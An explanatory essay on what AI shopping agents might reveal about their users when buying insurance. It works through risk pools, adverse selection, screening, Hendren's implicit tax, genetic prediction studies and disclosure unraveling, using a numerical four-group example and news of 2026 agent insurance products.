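# What an AI agent that shops for insurance should disclose about its user

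## How insurance pools risk and what a shopping agent does

An AI shopping agent is a program that looks for a product for its user and sometimes buys it. These agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT. In 2026 people began using them to shop for insurance, where the price depends on who is buying. An insurer wants to know how likely each customer is to make a claim, and the agent may have information about its user that would help the insurer estimate this.

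Suppose a user wants a critical-illness policy, which pays a lump sum if the holder develops a listed serious disease. The user's mother had breast cancer at a young age and carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene. The insurer asks about family history and raises its quote because of the answer. But the user has taken a genetic test that shows they did not inherit the variant, and the agent can read the laboratory report in the user's files. The agent has to decide whether it should show the insurer this report, which would lower the premium where the law lets the insurer consider it.

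If an agent considers only its own user, it seems to have little reason to withhold a good report. But other people's agents face the same choice, and if everyone with a good report sends it in, insurers will assume that those who send nothing are bad risks and charge them more. Economists call this disclosure unraveling.

### Pools, premiums and underwriting

A risk pool is a group of people with different risks who pay the same premium into a fund that pays their claims. Nobody in the pool knows who will fall ill. Each member accepts a certain but affordable payment in exchange for protection against a small chance of a ruinous loss.

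A buyer's fair premium equals that buyer's own expected claims, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by the payout. Someone with a 2% chance of claiming $50,000 has a fair premium of $1,000. Real premiums are higher because an insurer also has to pay its staff and make a profit.

Insurers set their prices through underwriting, which means assessing each applicant's risk. For a life policy, this usually involves a questionnaire on health, family history and smoking, and for larger sums it can include doctors' records or a blood test. The insurer may then accept the applicant at the standard price, charge more, exclude certain conditions, or refuse. Some laws instead require community rating, where everyone in a market or area pays the same premium whatever their health.

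Insurers give little weight to an applicant's unsupported statements, because anyone can claim to be healthy. They can, however, check a signed laboratory report or a record sent directly from a hospital's system. Favourable data is verifiable information of this kind that shows a person's risk is lower than the insurer would otherwise assume. A user can withhold such data but cannot fabricate it.

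### Four groups of applicants

Suppose four groups of equal size, A, B, C and D, apply for a critical-illness policy that pays $100,000. Each buyer pays one premium at the start. The groups differ in their chance of making a claim during the policy's term, but the insurer cannot tell them apart even after asking all its usual questions. The example leaves out costs, profit and interest.

| Group | Chance of a claim | Fair premium | Pooled premium | Difference |
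|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | $1,000 | $5,000 | pays $4,000 more |
| B | 3% | $3,000 | $5,000 | pays $2,000 more |
| C | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | none |
| D | 11% | $11,000 | $5,000 | pays $6,000 less |

With 1,000 people in each group, the insurer should expect 10 claims from A, 30 from B, 50 from C and 110 from D. That makes 200 claims and $20 million in payouts, which is exactly what the insurer collects from 4,000 premiums of $5,000.

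The pool's size makes its total cost predictable. If members fall ill independently of one another, the number of claims has a standard deviation of about 14, so the cost per member will be within $340 of $5,000 about two-thirds of the time. In a pool of only forty people, ten from each group, that range widens to about $3,400 either side of $5,000, and the fund could easily run out of money.

The four groups do not need to share a fund to spread the risk of bad luck in this way. The thousand members of A could insure one another for $1,000 each and still be fully protected against being one of the unlucky ten. The mixed pool also transfers $4 million from A and $2 million from B to D. Much of the disagreement about what an agent should disclose is about whether A and B owe D that money.

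A premium of $5,000 for everybody can come about in two ways. The insurer may be unable to see the differences, or a community-rating law may forbid it to act on them. Favourable data has a cash value only in the first case. (Either way the pool is exposed to adverse selection, the tendency of people who know they are high-risk to buy more cover when everyone faces the same price.)

If one member of A proves which group they belong to, an insurer competing for customers will offer them a premium close to $1,000. The other 3,999 people have total expected claims of $19,999,000, or about $5,001 each. The member of A saves about $4,000, and everyone else pays about a dollar more. An agent for someone in B could save its user about $2,000 in the same way. An agent for someone in C has nothing to gain yet, because C's fair premium is the same as the pooled premium.

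### Where health data can change the price

In the United States, companies that sell life, disability and long-term care insurance to individuals may generally ask about health and set prices based on the answers. Critical-illness cover works similarly when people buy it themselves, though many Americans get it through an employer with few or no health questions. Medical insurance is the main exception, because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets insurers in the individual and small-group markets, which include the government marketplaces, vary the premium for a given plan only by age, location, tobacco use and family size. A clean genetic result therefore doesn't lower the premium for someone who buys one of these plans. The rule doesn't cover short-term health plans or Medigap policies, which top up the public Medicare programme for older people. In most states, Medigap insurers may set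 prices based on health once a buyer's first enrolment window has closed.

Taxes pay for most medical care in Britain, so the question of what to disclose arises mainly for life insurance, critical-illness cover and income protection, the British name for disability insurance. Insurers underwrite all three based on the applicant's health. Almost no insurer there sells long-term care insurance in advance, but people can buy an annuity that pays care fees from the day they need care. Bad health lowers the annuity's price because the insurer expects to pay for fewer years, so which data counts as favourable depends on what the user is buying.

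Australian law requires private health insurers to charge the same premium for the same cover regardless of health, although people who join after age 30 can face a surcharge. Australian life and disability insurers do underwrite people who apply individually. In Germany, the public sickness funds, which cover most of the population, charge a share of income, while private health insurers assess a new customer's health and may add a surcharge based on it.

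All of these places treat genetic results differently from other information. Several countries restrict their use even where an insurer may ask about everything else, and in some of them the discount in the opening case would be illegal.

### What insurance agents do in late 2026

In early December 2026, the insurance that AI systems can quote is mostly for cars and homes. Health records have almost no effect on those prices.

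The first two insurance apps in ChatGPT appeared in February, one for car insurance from Insurify, an American comparison site, and one for home insurance from the Spanish insurer Tuio. Investors were alarmed, and an index of US insurance shares fell 3.9% in a day, although neither app let anyone buy a policy inside the chat, as Divine points out in *Stock Shock*. Insurify's app at first showed estimates instead of real quotes. Its founders told Insurance Journal in March that this was because of concerns about the privacy and security of personal information (*Insurify's Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI*, 2026).

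That changed within months. In August, Insurify (2026) announced real-time personal quotes inside ChatGPT. *Can You Actually Buy Car Insurance Through AI?* (Market Realist, 2026), a hands-on review, found that the quotes worked in 11 states. The review praises Insurify but doesn't mention Liberty Mutual's rival app. By June, according to *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026), that app was the first from a major US insurer and offered quotes to drivers in seven states.

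More insurance shopping tools arrived in the autumn. Luva, a comparison service with its own conversational AI, offers car quotes in all 50 states, according to Beinsure's *Luva, backed by EverQuote, launches AI-powered insurance comparison platform* (2026). In October, Recamara (2026) reported in *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* that Kin, an American home insurer, had opened its quoting system to ChatGPT. Kin used WebMCP, which lets a website offer its functions directly to an AI agent so the agent doesn't have to click through pages meant for people. In Britain, Ageas said its Esure brand was the country's first motor insurer to give a direct quote through ChatGPT (Simms, 2026, *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*). The comparison site MoneySuperMarket had already added home and pet insurance to its own ChatGPT app (FinTech Global, *MoneySuperMarket adds capabilities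 to ChatGPT insurance app*).

Most of these tools don't complete the sale themselves. Market Realist's tester chose a quote in the chat and then went to the insurer's site, where the form was already filled in. For some insurers, Insurify's licensed agency completes the purchase. But the French broker APRIL lets users of its APRIL Moto app get a quote and buy the policy in one flow, as Rosanes reports. The company Buddy also supports quoting, payment and binding (the step that puts cover into force) through AI agents, though only in early access, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026).

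An app inside a chatbot waits for the user to ask, while a personal agent keeps working in the background with standing access to the user's accounts and files. This makes the personal agent much more like the agent in the opening case. Meta has one called Muse, and OpenAI launched its own, dots, on September 29. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents" with controls over what they may access and a step for approving actions. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that dots began as a product for paying ChatGPT customers, while Muse is free and Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions. An agent whose maker earns money from each sale has a possible conflict of interest, even when no health data is involved.

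On September 23 the insurance marketplace Insurify blocked Meta's AI agent Muse from its site, saying that the agent showed users prices without the limits, deductibles and eligibility conditions. "An insurance quote is an offer of coverage, not just a price," its spokesperson said, as quoted by Hemenway (2026) in *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*. Insurify has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its own pages, but its complaint is fair, since the cheapest policy may be cheap because it covers less. PYMNTS reported on December 3 that Insurify and another American marketplace, The Zebra, had opened to consumers' personal agents, with conditions, and that the insurer Lemonade was preparing to do the same. A day earlier, Visavadia (2026) reported in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT* that the British site was bringing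 its comparisons to dots.

No one knows how many people will shop this way. Meyer Shields, an insurance analyst whom Divine interviewed, estimated that people probably buy less than 10% of US home insurance directly, without a human agent, though people predicted three decades ago that the internet would replace brokers.

### Health records and the missing link

For a car quote, the Insurify app asks for the address, the vehicle, the driver's history, any earlier insurance and the cover the user wants. Its first version also considered age and credit, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026). AI shopping apps barely cover life insurance so far. The only clear example is in Britain, where Aviva (2026) extended its ChatGPT app in June to give an initial life insurance quote. The customer applies and pays on Aviva's website, and the company did not say in its announcement which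 health details, if any, the app asks for.

Users can also give AI assistants their medical records. Since January, ChatGPT has had a health feature that users can connect to Apple Health, the patient portals of some American hospitals and clinics, and Function Health, which sells laboratory tests, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* proposes, among other uses, helping people weigh insurance options against their own pattern of medical care. That use informs the user without showing the record to the insurer. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, binds health providers and insurers but not a chatbot company that receives records from a patient, as a privacy lawyer explained in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). HIPAA also would not stop patients from passing on their own copies.

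The components for one exist, but none of these companies has announced an agent that sends a user's medical records or genetic results to an insurer to get a better price. The closest example is in business insurance. Raphaël Vullierme, whose company WaniWani built the technology behind Tuio's app, told Divine that businesses now connect AI assistants to their accounting, payroll and contract software, and that the assistant answers the insurer's questions while a person only checks the answers. Vullierme sells this kind of system and has reason to promote it, but Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, had a similar experience when he tested dots. The agent helped complete an insurance broker's document by finding a lease, looking through city websites and checking budget files.

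Vullierme expects insurers to respond by asking more detailed questions, since long forms no longer burden the customer. For life or critical-illness insurance, the useful details would be medical.

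## How hidden information drives low-risk people out of a pool

The pooled premium of $5,000 pays for all the claims only if all four groups buy the policy. But critical-illness insurance is optional, and people who know they are low-risk may decide that $5,000 is too much. This leads to adverse selection, where people who know they are low-risk buy less cover or none, those who know they are high-risk stay, and the insurer ends up with worse risks than it priced for.

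### A pool that loses three of its four groups

Suppose that everyone in the example knows which group they belong to, perhaps because an agent has read their medical records, and that nobody will pay more than 1.5 times their own fair premium. The limit is then $1,500 for A, $4,500 for B, $7,500 for C and $16,500 for D.

| Premium | Who buys | Expected claims per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | C and D | $8,000 |
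| $8,000 | D | $11,000 |
| $11,000 | D | $11,000 |

At $5,000, A and B leave. The insurer now loses an average of $3,000 per policy, so it raises the price to $8,000. That is $500 more than C will pay, so C leaves too, and D pays $11,000.

People in groups A, B and C are willing to pay 50% more than their expected claims, so an insurer that could recognise them would sell to them. With 1,000 people in each group, the cover they go without is worth $4.5 million more to them than it would cost to provide.

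Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described the same process with used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will offer only an average price, so owners of good cars don't sell. The average car on sale then gets worse and the price falls again, sometimes until nobody trades. Akerlof thought this explained why Americans over 65 had found it so hard to buy medical insurance. As the price rises, the people still willing to pay it are increasingly those who are sure they will need treatment. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures are only suggestive, since many older people had also lost an employer's plan or had less money.

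Akerlof used the argument to defend Medicare. Everyone might be willing to pay the expected cost of their own care, yet no private insurer could sell them a policy because any price would attract too many bad risks. Compulsory cover solves this. If all 4,000 people in the example have to buy, the premium stays at $5,000 and covers the claims. But A pays $5,000 for something worth at most $1,500 to them, so compulsion keeps the pool together by making A and B subsidize D.

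A voluntary pool can also stay together if people want insurance badly enough. C will stay with D at $8,000 if people will pay 1.6 times their fair premium. B will join them if people will pay about 2.1 times their fair premium, because a pool of B, C and D costs $6,333 per person. A will join only if people will pay five times their fair premium.

The limit of 1.5 is roughly what a standard model of risk aversion would predict. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth hurts equally whether one is rich or poor. Someone with this utility and $150,000 who might lose $100,000 would pay at most 1.55 to 1.64 times the fair premium for full cover, depending on their group. C would then pay up to $8,017 and stay in the pool at $8,000, but almost any allowance for the insurer's costs would push C out.

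Real buyers also differ in how cautious they are, and this can offset adverse selection. Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) point out in *Genetic Adverse Selection* that people who dislike risk own more life insurance and on average are less likely to die early. They also note that earlier studies of long-term care insurance mostly found little or no link between owning a policy and needing care. People did have private information about their risk, but other differences between buyers seem to have cancelled out its effect.

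### Screening with a menu of policies

So far the insurer has sold only one policy. It could instead offer several with different amounts of cover and learn about its customers from what they choose, which is called screening. In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Rothschild and Stiglitz worked out what happens when competing insurers do this.

Their model has two types of buyer, low-risk and high-risk, who are alike in everything except their chance of a loss. Buyers know their own type, while insurers know only how common each type is. A buyer has wealth W and may suffer a loss L with probability p. A policy has a premium P and pays an amount q after a loss. Buyers choose the policy that gives them the highest expected utility:

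(1 − p) × U(W − P) + p × U(W − L − P + q)

An insurer breaks even on a policy when P equals q times the average risk of the people who buy it. Competition pushes every policy to this point, because a rival can undercut any policy that makes a profit. The market is in equilibrium when no policy on sale loses money and nobody could add one that attracts customers without losing money.

Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that a policy bought by both high-risk and low-risk buyers cannot be part of an equilibrium. Suppose 2% of buyers have an 11% risk and the other 98% have a 1% risk, and that everyone has logarithmic utility, $150,000 in wealth and a possible loss of $100,000. An insurer could break even by selling everyone full cover for $1,200. A rival could then offer $90,000 of cover for $1,000. Low-risk buyers would switch, since they would save $200 and probably never need the other $10,000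 of cover, while high-risk buyers would prefer to keep full cover. The rival would expect claims of $900 per policy and make $100 on each. The first insurer would be left with only high-risk customers, who each pay $1,200 but have expected claims of $11,000.

If there is an equilibrium, then, each type must buy a different policy. Take groups A and D from the example, with risks of 1% and 11%, in equal numbers. D gets full cover at its fair premium of $11,000, which leaves each member with $139,000 whether or not they fall ill. A would like full cover for $1,000, but no insurer can offer it because everyone in D would buy it too. A's policy therefore has to satisfy an incentive constraint: D must not prefer it to D's own policy. At A's fair price of one cent per dollar of cover, the largest policy that meets this condition solves the equation

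0.89 × ln(150,000 − 0.01q) + 0.11 × ln(50,000 + 0.99q) = ln(139,000)

The left side is D's expected utility from A's policy, and the right side is D's utility from full cover. The answer is about $26,400 of cover for a $264 premium.

People in A pay a fair price per dollar of cover but can't buy enough. Someone in A who falls ill has about $76,000 left, compared with $149,000 if they could have bought full cover for $1,000. For each member of A, being underinsured is as bad as losing about $273 for certain. People in D gain nothing from this, since they would also pay $11,000 in a market without any low-risk people. As Rothschild and Stiglitz point out, if high-risk people admitted their risk, low-risk people would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

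Sometimes the market has no equilibrium. In the earlier example where only 2% of buyers are high-risk, low-risk buyers would rather pay $1,200 for full cover than $264 for a quarter of it. An insurer charging slightly more than $1,200 for full cover could therefore attract everyone away from the separate policies, but a rival could then take its low-risk customers with the $90,000 policy. With these numbers, no equilibrium exists if fewer than about 3.5% of buyers are high-risk, or fewer than about 5% if an insurer can use the profit on one policy to subsidise another.

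Rothschild and Stiglitz found this result disturbing, but real insurance markets don't seem to cycle like this. The problem may be their assumption that each insurer ignores how its rivals will respond. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) developed a different model of competition, partly because the original model often has no equilibrium. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018), in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, found that an equilibrium always exists when insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

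Another assumption, that insurers know each customer's total cover, matters more for shopping agents. The menu fails without it, because someone in D could buy four of the small policies and get about $105,600 of cover for $1,056. Rothschild and Stiglitz defend the assumption by noting that many policies exclude losses that another policy already covers. But critical-illness policies pay a lump sum, so a person can collect on several. Few people would bother to fill in four applications, but an agent can do it in minutes. To keep using small policies to sort customers, insurers would have to ask about other cover and check the answers.

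### How much hidden information a market can bear

Insurers refuse some applicants outright, even though they could usually quote a higher price to cover someone in poor health. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, argues that they do this because these applicants know too much that the insurer doesn't. For example, an insurer can see that someone has had a stroke, but not whether that person's children would look after them at home. If it offered long-term care insurance to everyone who had had a stroke, the buyers would mostly be those who expected to need a nursing home.

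Hendren measured the problem with what is now known as the implicit tax. This is the extra amount a person would have to pay, above their own fair price, to share a pool with everyone whose risk is at least as high as theirs. For a person with risk p, it is

[E ÷ (1 − E)] ÷ [p ÷ (1 − p)] − 1

where E is the average risk of everyone at or above p. In the example, C would have to share a pool with D. Their average risk is 8% and C's own risk is 5%, so C's implicit tax is 65%. (The simple ratio of premiums gives 60%. Hendren's formula compares odds, which makes a small difference when the risk is low.) The implicit tax is 119% for B and 421% for A.

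Hendren proved that if nobody in a market is willing to pay their implicit tax, an insurer can't break even with any policy or menu of policies. To test whether this explained why insurers refuse to cover some people, Hendren used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Participants estimate how likely they are to enter a nursing home, for instance, and the survey later records whether they did. From these data, Hendren estimated how much people knew about their own risk beyond what an insurer could see, and found the lowest implicit tax for anyone up to the 80th percentile of risk.

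Among people whom insurers would refuse, this figure was 83% for long-term care insurance, 66% for disability insurance and 43% for life insurance. Among people whom insurers would accept, it was 16%, 7% and 35%. Later researchers have used the gap between 35% and 43% as a rough dividing line between markets that work and markets that have collapsed. The line is very rough because both numbers come from life insurance, where the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

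### What genetic prediction could do to critical-illness insurance

In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) used the implicit tax to study what would happen to critical-illness insurance, the kind of policy in the example, if buyers knew their genetic risks and the law stopped insurers from using that information. The figures below come from their May 2026 revision.

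Their study is about polygenic indexes, scores that predict a disease by adding up the small effects of very many genetic variants. Companies already sell these predictions with at-home DNA tests, often for less than $150. Everyone has a polygenic score, but only a few people carry a rare harmful variant like the BRCA1 variant in the opening case. Such a variant has a large effect on its carriers, and insurers can often detect the risk from family history. Azevedo and colleagues therefore think rare variants are unlikely to cause much selection, although they also cite an actuarial model by Robert Howard that found a high level of selection from rare mutations for six conditions.

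Azevedo and colleagues used data on 446,570 people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, which holds DNA, survey answers and health records for about 500,000 people who joined between the ages of 40 and 69. For each of seven diseases, they modelled a policy that a person buys at 35 and that pays a lump sum if the disease appears by 65. They also modelled two combined policies, one for men and one for women, each covering six of the diseases.

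First they predicted everyone's risk from things an insurer can ask about, including smoking, weight, blood pressure and family history. People whose predicted risk was within 25% of the average went into a standard class and paid the same premium. Then they added the polygenic index and looked at how widely risks varied within that class, a variation that only the buyers would see.

Azevedo and colleagues also needed to guess how good the indexes will become. The current index for prostate cancer explains 9.9% of the variation in men's underlying risk. No index can be expected to explain more than the share that comes from genetic differences, so estimates of that share suggest the limit. For prostate cancer, the estimate is 18% from a study of measured genetic variants and 57% from studies of twins. They used these two kinds of estimate as the low and high forecasts for each disease, without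 predicting when the indexes would reach those levels.

The table shows the lowest implicit tax up to the 80th percentile of risk, as in Hendren's study.

| Policy | No genetic data | Current index | Future index, low forecast | Future index, high forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 7% | 118% | over 1,000% | over 1,000% |
| Breast cancer | 7% | 37% | 58% | 110% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65% | 134% |
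| Colorectal cancer | 6% | 27% | 62% | 410% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87% | 427% |
| Schizophrenia | 6% | 42% | 178% | over 1,000% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 6% | 37% | 71% | over 1,000% |
| Six diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54% | 244% |
| Six diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46% | 146% |

The last two rows matter most because real policies typically cover 20 to 50 conditions. Combining diseases in one policy reduces selection, since someone with a bad score for one disease may have a good score for another. With current indexes, both combined policies are in the range where Hendren found that insurers still sell. With the low forecast, they are slightly above 43%, the level at which Hendren found a collapsed market. With the high forecast, they are far beyond anything Hendren observed, and men in the same standard class would all get the same quote even though their risk would range from 0.7%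 at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th.

Hardly anyone develops Alzheimer's disease before 65, so the calculation divides by a tiny risk. This makes the figures for the disease very large, but they are less alarming than they look.

Ordinary health questions also greatly reduce adverse selection in these markets. If insurers couldn't ask any, the implicit tax for the men's combined policy would be 69% even without genetic data. Asking them lowers it to 9%, but today's polygenic indexes would raise it to 31%.

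These results assume that everyone knows their index. If only 10% did, there wouldn't be much selection however accurate the indexes became. If half did, the single-disease policies would still have serious selection problems with either future index. Selection in the combined policies would be just below Hendren's range for collapsed markets with the low forecast and inside it with the high one. Personal agents could raise the share of people who know. Someone who took a DNA test years ago out of curiosity about their ancestors may never have thought about what it means for their insurance, but an agent with access to the file could work it out.

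The implicit tax doesn't account for how much people want insurance, so Azevedo and colleagues also built a model of supply and demand. They based it on heart disease among people in the Health and Retirement Study, whose answers to other questions showed how cautious they were. The model starts with 30% of people buying the policy, roughly the share in Britain. This falls to 21% when buyers know their current index, and to zero with either future index.

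This seems too strong to take literally. Azevedo and colleagues explain in their online appendix that they set the insurer's fixed cost at 26 cents per dollar of cover to match the market, so only about half of the premiums go towards claims. People who buy at that price already get little benefit from insurance, and it may not take much to drive them away. A market with lower costs might survive. But heart disease policies were among those least affected by selection in the main study, so they weren't an easy case to choose.

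The study has other limits. It assumes that people combine genetic and ordinary risk factors correctly, that they all buy at 35 and never cancel, and that insurers don't get better at predicting disease from non-genetic data. Above all, Azevedo and colleagues measured what people could know about their risk, but didn't observe anyone deciding whether to buy insurance after seeing a polygenic index. Maxwell, Russell and colleagues (2020) left the same gap in *Multifactorial disorders and polygenic risk scores*. They used the UK Biobank to show that polygenic scores add information about risk beyond what underwriters normally use, and they called for research on whether people would change their insurance because of that information.

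### What people do when they learn their risk

The best evidence on that question comes from diseases strongly influenced by a single gene. Huntington's disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and often leaves people needing care for ten years or more. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a test has been able to show whether they did.

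Oster and colleagues studied about 1,000 people who had a parent with Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test when the study began. About 10% took it during the following years. In the general population, 10% of people owned long-term care insurance, compared with 25% of those at risk of Huntington's and nearly half of those who had learned that they carried the gene. Most of the increase among carriers came after the test, which suggests that the result caused it. However, few people took the test, and Oster and colleagues had to infer some test results from later symptoms or self-reports.

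Learning about a less certain risk also seems to affect what people buy. The APOE4 variant makes Alzheimer's disease two to three times as likely. Azevedo and colleagues cite two studies in which carriers were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy, or plan to buy, long-term care insurance. The 5.76 figure comes from a trial that followed only 148 people for a year, and the figure counts any change to long-term care cover. The same trial found no significant difference in health, life or disability insurance.

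These studies are better evidence that people buy insurance after bad news than that they drop it after good news. In the Huntington's study, people who learned that they didn't carry the gene were not significantly less likely to own insurance than people who hadn't taken the test. Perhaps they kept the policies they had. An agent that reviews its user's insurance every year would be less likely to keep an overpriced policy, so low-risk people could leave pools more often than they have in the past.

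Oster and colleagues also modeled a single insurer that sells long-term care cover to people with ordinary risks and to people who know they will need care. In their model, once the second group reaches about 3% of the population, the insurer sells only to that group. In 2009 they calculated that the genetic tests then available would identify only about 0.1% of people as high-risk, even if everyone eligible took them. Polygenic indexes make that estimate less reassuring, because people can use them to learn about their risk of many common diseases.

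### An agent that reveals nothing can still cause selection

In all these cases, the insurer never learns what the buyer knows. An agent could therefore cause adverse selection without disclosing any of its user's data, by using that data to decide what to buy. Akerlof quotes a similar point from an insurance textbook, that selection can arise whenever people are free to choose whether to buy, how much to buy, which plan to have or when to cancel.

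So compulsory cover may not be enough to protect a pool. Suppose a law requires all four groups to buy insurance and imposes community rating within each plan. People can choose between a plan that pays $100,000 and one that pays $26,400, and each plan's premiums must cover its own claims. Everyone starts in the larger plan, paying $5,000, and has the same wealth and logarithmic utility as before.

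Agents for A and B notice that their users are unlikely to claim and move them to the smaller plan, where the premium is $528. The larger plan now has only C and D and must charge $8,000. At that price C is also better off in the smaller plan, and C's move raises the smaller plan's premium to $792. D still prefers full cover and, now alone in the larger plan, pays $11,000. D pays as much as when the others could go without insurance, even though everyone is insured as the law requires and the agents have told the insurers nothing about anyone's health.

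Real community-rated markets have some protection against this. Under the Affordable Care Act, insurers with healthier members make payments to insurers with sicker ones, and an insurer can't charge more for one of its individual plans just because sicker people choose it. Large American employers often limit the number of plans they offer and adjust how much they contribute to each, as Azevedo and Gottlieb note. These rules do less to stop healthy people from leaving the market. An agent could notice that its user hardly ever sees a doctor and suggest cancelling their health insurance, then buying it again at the next annual enrolment if their records start to look worse. This would be a serious gamble, since the user could have a car accident before they could buy insurance again, but some users would take it.

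OpenAI already suggests using ChatGPT to compare insurance plans based on a user's health data. Many people now stay in the same plan for years because comparing the alternatives is tedious, and their inertia probably helps keep healthy people in the pool. It is hard to say how much of this inertia would disappear if agents did the comparing.

Withholding favourable data from an insurer therefore doesn't necessarily help people with worse risks. The user in the opening case, for example, didn't inherit their mother's BRCA1 variant. If the agent keeps the report private, the insurer will quote a higher premium because of the family history. The user knows this premium is too high for their risk and may sensibly decide not to buy, and the pool then loses a low-risk member. To keep that user in the pool at the higher price, the agent would have to ignore the report both when filling in the application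 and when deciding whether to buy.

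## Why silence comes to be read as bad news

In adverse selection, low-risk people leave the insurance pool because they can't prove that their risk is low. In disclosure unraveling they can prove it, so they stay insured at a lower price and the price for everyone else rises. Those with lower-than-average risk among the rest then have a reason to show their data too, and this repeats until insurers assume that anyone who shows nothing belongs to the worst group.

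To separate this from adverse selection, suppose all 4,000 people in the example buy full cover whatever it costs. Everyone holds a verified record that shows which group they belong to and can send it to insurers for free. Insurers compete, so anyone who sends a record pays their own fair premium. Everyone else pays the no-disclosure price, which is the average of their fair premiums.

| Round | Who shows data | Who shows nothing | No-disclosure price |
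|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | A, B, C and D | $5,000 |
| 1 | A and B | C and D | $8,000 |
| 2 | A, B and C | D | $11,000 |

In the first round, A and B disclose, and their premiums fall to $1,000 and $3,000. C had no reason to disclose while the pooled premium was $5,000, but the premium without disclosure is now $8,000, and C can return to $5,000 by disclosing. D is then the only one left, and pays $11,000 with or without showing a record.

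C pays $5,000 before and after. The only change for C is that an insurer now has their medical data. Keeping that data private costs a member of C nothing at the start and $3,000 after A and B have disclosed. Once the rest of C has disclosed too, it costs nearly $6,000, because the one silent member would share a price with everyone in D.

D also paid $11,000 under adverse selection, but in that case the other three groups went without insurance. Here everyone is insured, and D pays more because the others could prove they were better risks.

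### The Grossman–Milgrom argument

*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains the general principle with a well-known example about oranges. A buyer can't open a crate before it arrives, but knows that it holds at most 100 oranges and that the law punishes sellers who lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so. A silent seller can then have at most 99, so a seller with 99 will say so too, and this continues down to the seller with a single orange.

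Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in a separate paper, both published the argument in 1981. In the case of insurance, suppose the market has settled, so that nobody could pay less by changing what they show, and suppose the people who show nothing have different levels of risk. The price for showing nothing is the average of their fair premiums. Because those premiums differ, the average is higher than the lowest of them, so the lowest-risk people in the silent group are paying more than their fair premium. They could pay less by showing their data, which contradicts the assumption that the market has settled. Everyone in the silent group must therefore have the same risk. It must also be the highest risk in the market, or people with a higher risk would hide their data to get the silent group's price.

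The proof needs six assumptions:

- People can withhold evidence but can't fake it.
- Showing it costs nothing.
- The insurer knows that every applicant has it.
- The insurer draws the right conclusion when someone shows nothing.
- Everyone agrees which data are good, so evidence that lowers one person's price would lower anyone's.
- Competition gives people who disclose a price that matches their risk.

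Under these assumptions, vague evidence doesn't help either. If someone proves only that their risk is no higher than 5%, the insurer will assume it is exactly 5%, because a person with a lower risk would have proved that instead.

### When showing data has a cost

Jovanovic and Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s that unraveling can stop partway if disclosure is costly. The cost might be a fee or an afternoon spent requesting records, or simply how much someone dislikes a stranger reading them. In the example, A saves $4,000 by being the first group to disclose. If A does so alone, the no-disclosure price rises to $6,333 and B can save $3,333. If B follows, C can save $3,000. With the same cost for everyone, and starting from a pool in which nobody discloses, the result is:

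| Cost of showing data | Who stays silent | No-disclosure price |
|---|---|---|
| More than $4,000 | A, B, C and D | $5,000 |
| $3,334 to $4,000 | B, C and D | $6,333 |
| $3,001 to $3,333 | C and D | $8,000 |
| $3,000 or less | D | $11,000 |

If the cost of disclosing falls from just over $4,000 to $3,000, this market goes from complete privacy to none. Few people would find collecting their medical records that hard, so with these premiums only a strong wish for privacy could keep C silent. But if the policy paid $10,000 instead of $100,000, the thresholds would be $300 to $400, and a few hours of paperwork might put people off. An agent that can fetch and send the records removes that obstacle.

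Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general condition that covers both free and costly disclosure. They write about managers deciding whether to tell investors what a company is worth, but the condition also works for insurance if a low premium takes the place of a high share price. Let r be a person's fair premium, c that person's own cost of disclosing, and N the no-disclosure price. The person discloses only if

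r + c ≤ N

and N has to equal the average fair premium of the people who don't:

N = E[r | r + c > N]

The cost of disclosure, c, can differ from person to person, and the insurer doesn't observe it. If c is zero for everyone, the model gives the Grossman–Milgrom result. If c is the same positive amount for everyone, it becomes the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia.

The second equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that disclosure costs everyone $4,500. If nobody discloses, the price is $5,000, and even A has no reason to disclose, since A would spend $4,500 to save $4,000. But suppose insurers already assume that silent applicants belong to D and charge them $11,000. C will then disclose, because $5,000 plus the $4,500 cost is less than $11,000, and so will A and B. Only D stays silent, so the insurers' assumption is correct. Yet all four groups are worse off than if nobody had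 disclosed, including A, whose total cost is now $5,500.

Bertomeu and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that a disclosure cost is enough to prevent unraveling. They prove that full disclosure is possible whenever nobody's cost exceeds their gain from not being taken for the worst case. D gains nothing, so D would stay silent at any positive cost, but insurers would still know who D was. In some markets with a small fixed cost, full disclosure is the only possible outcome, because very bad cases are so common that silence always carries a heavy penalty.

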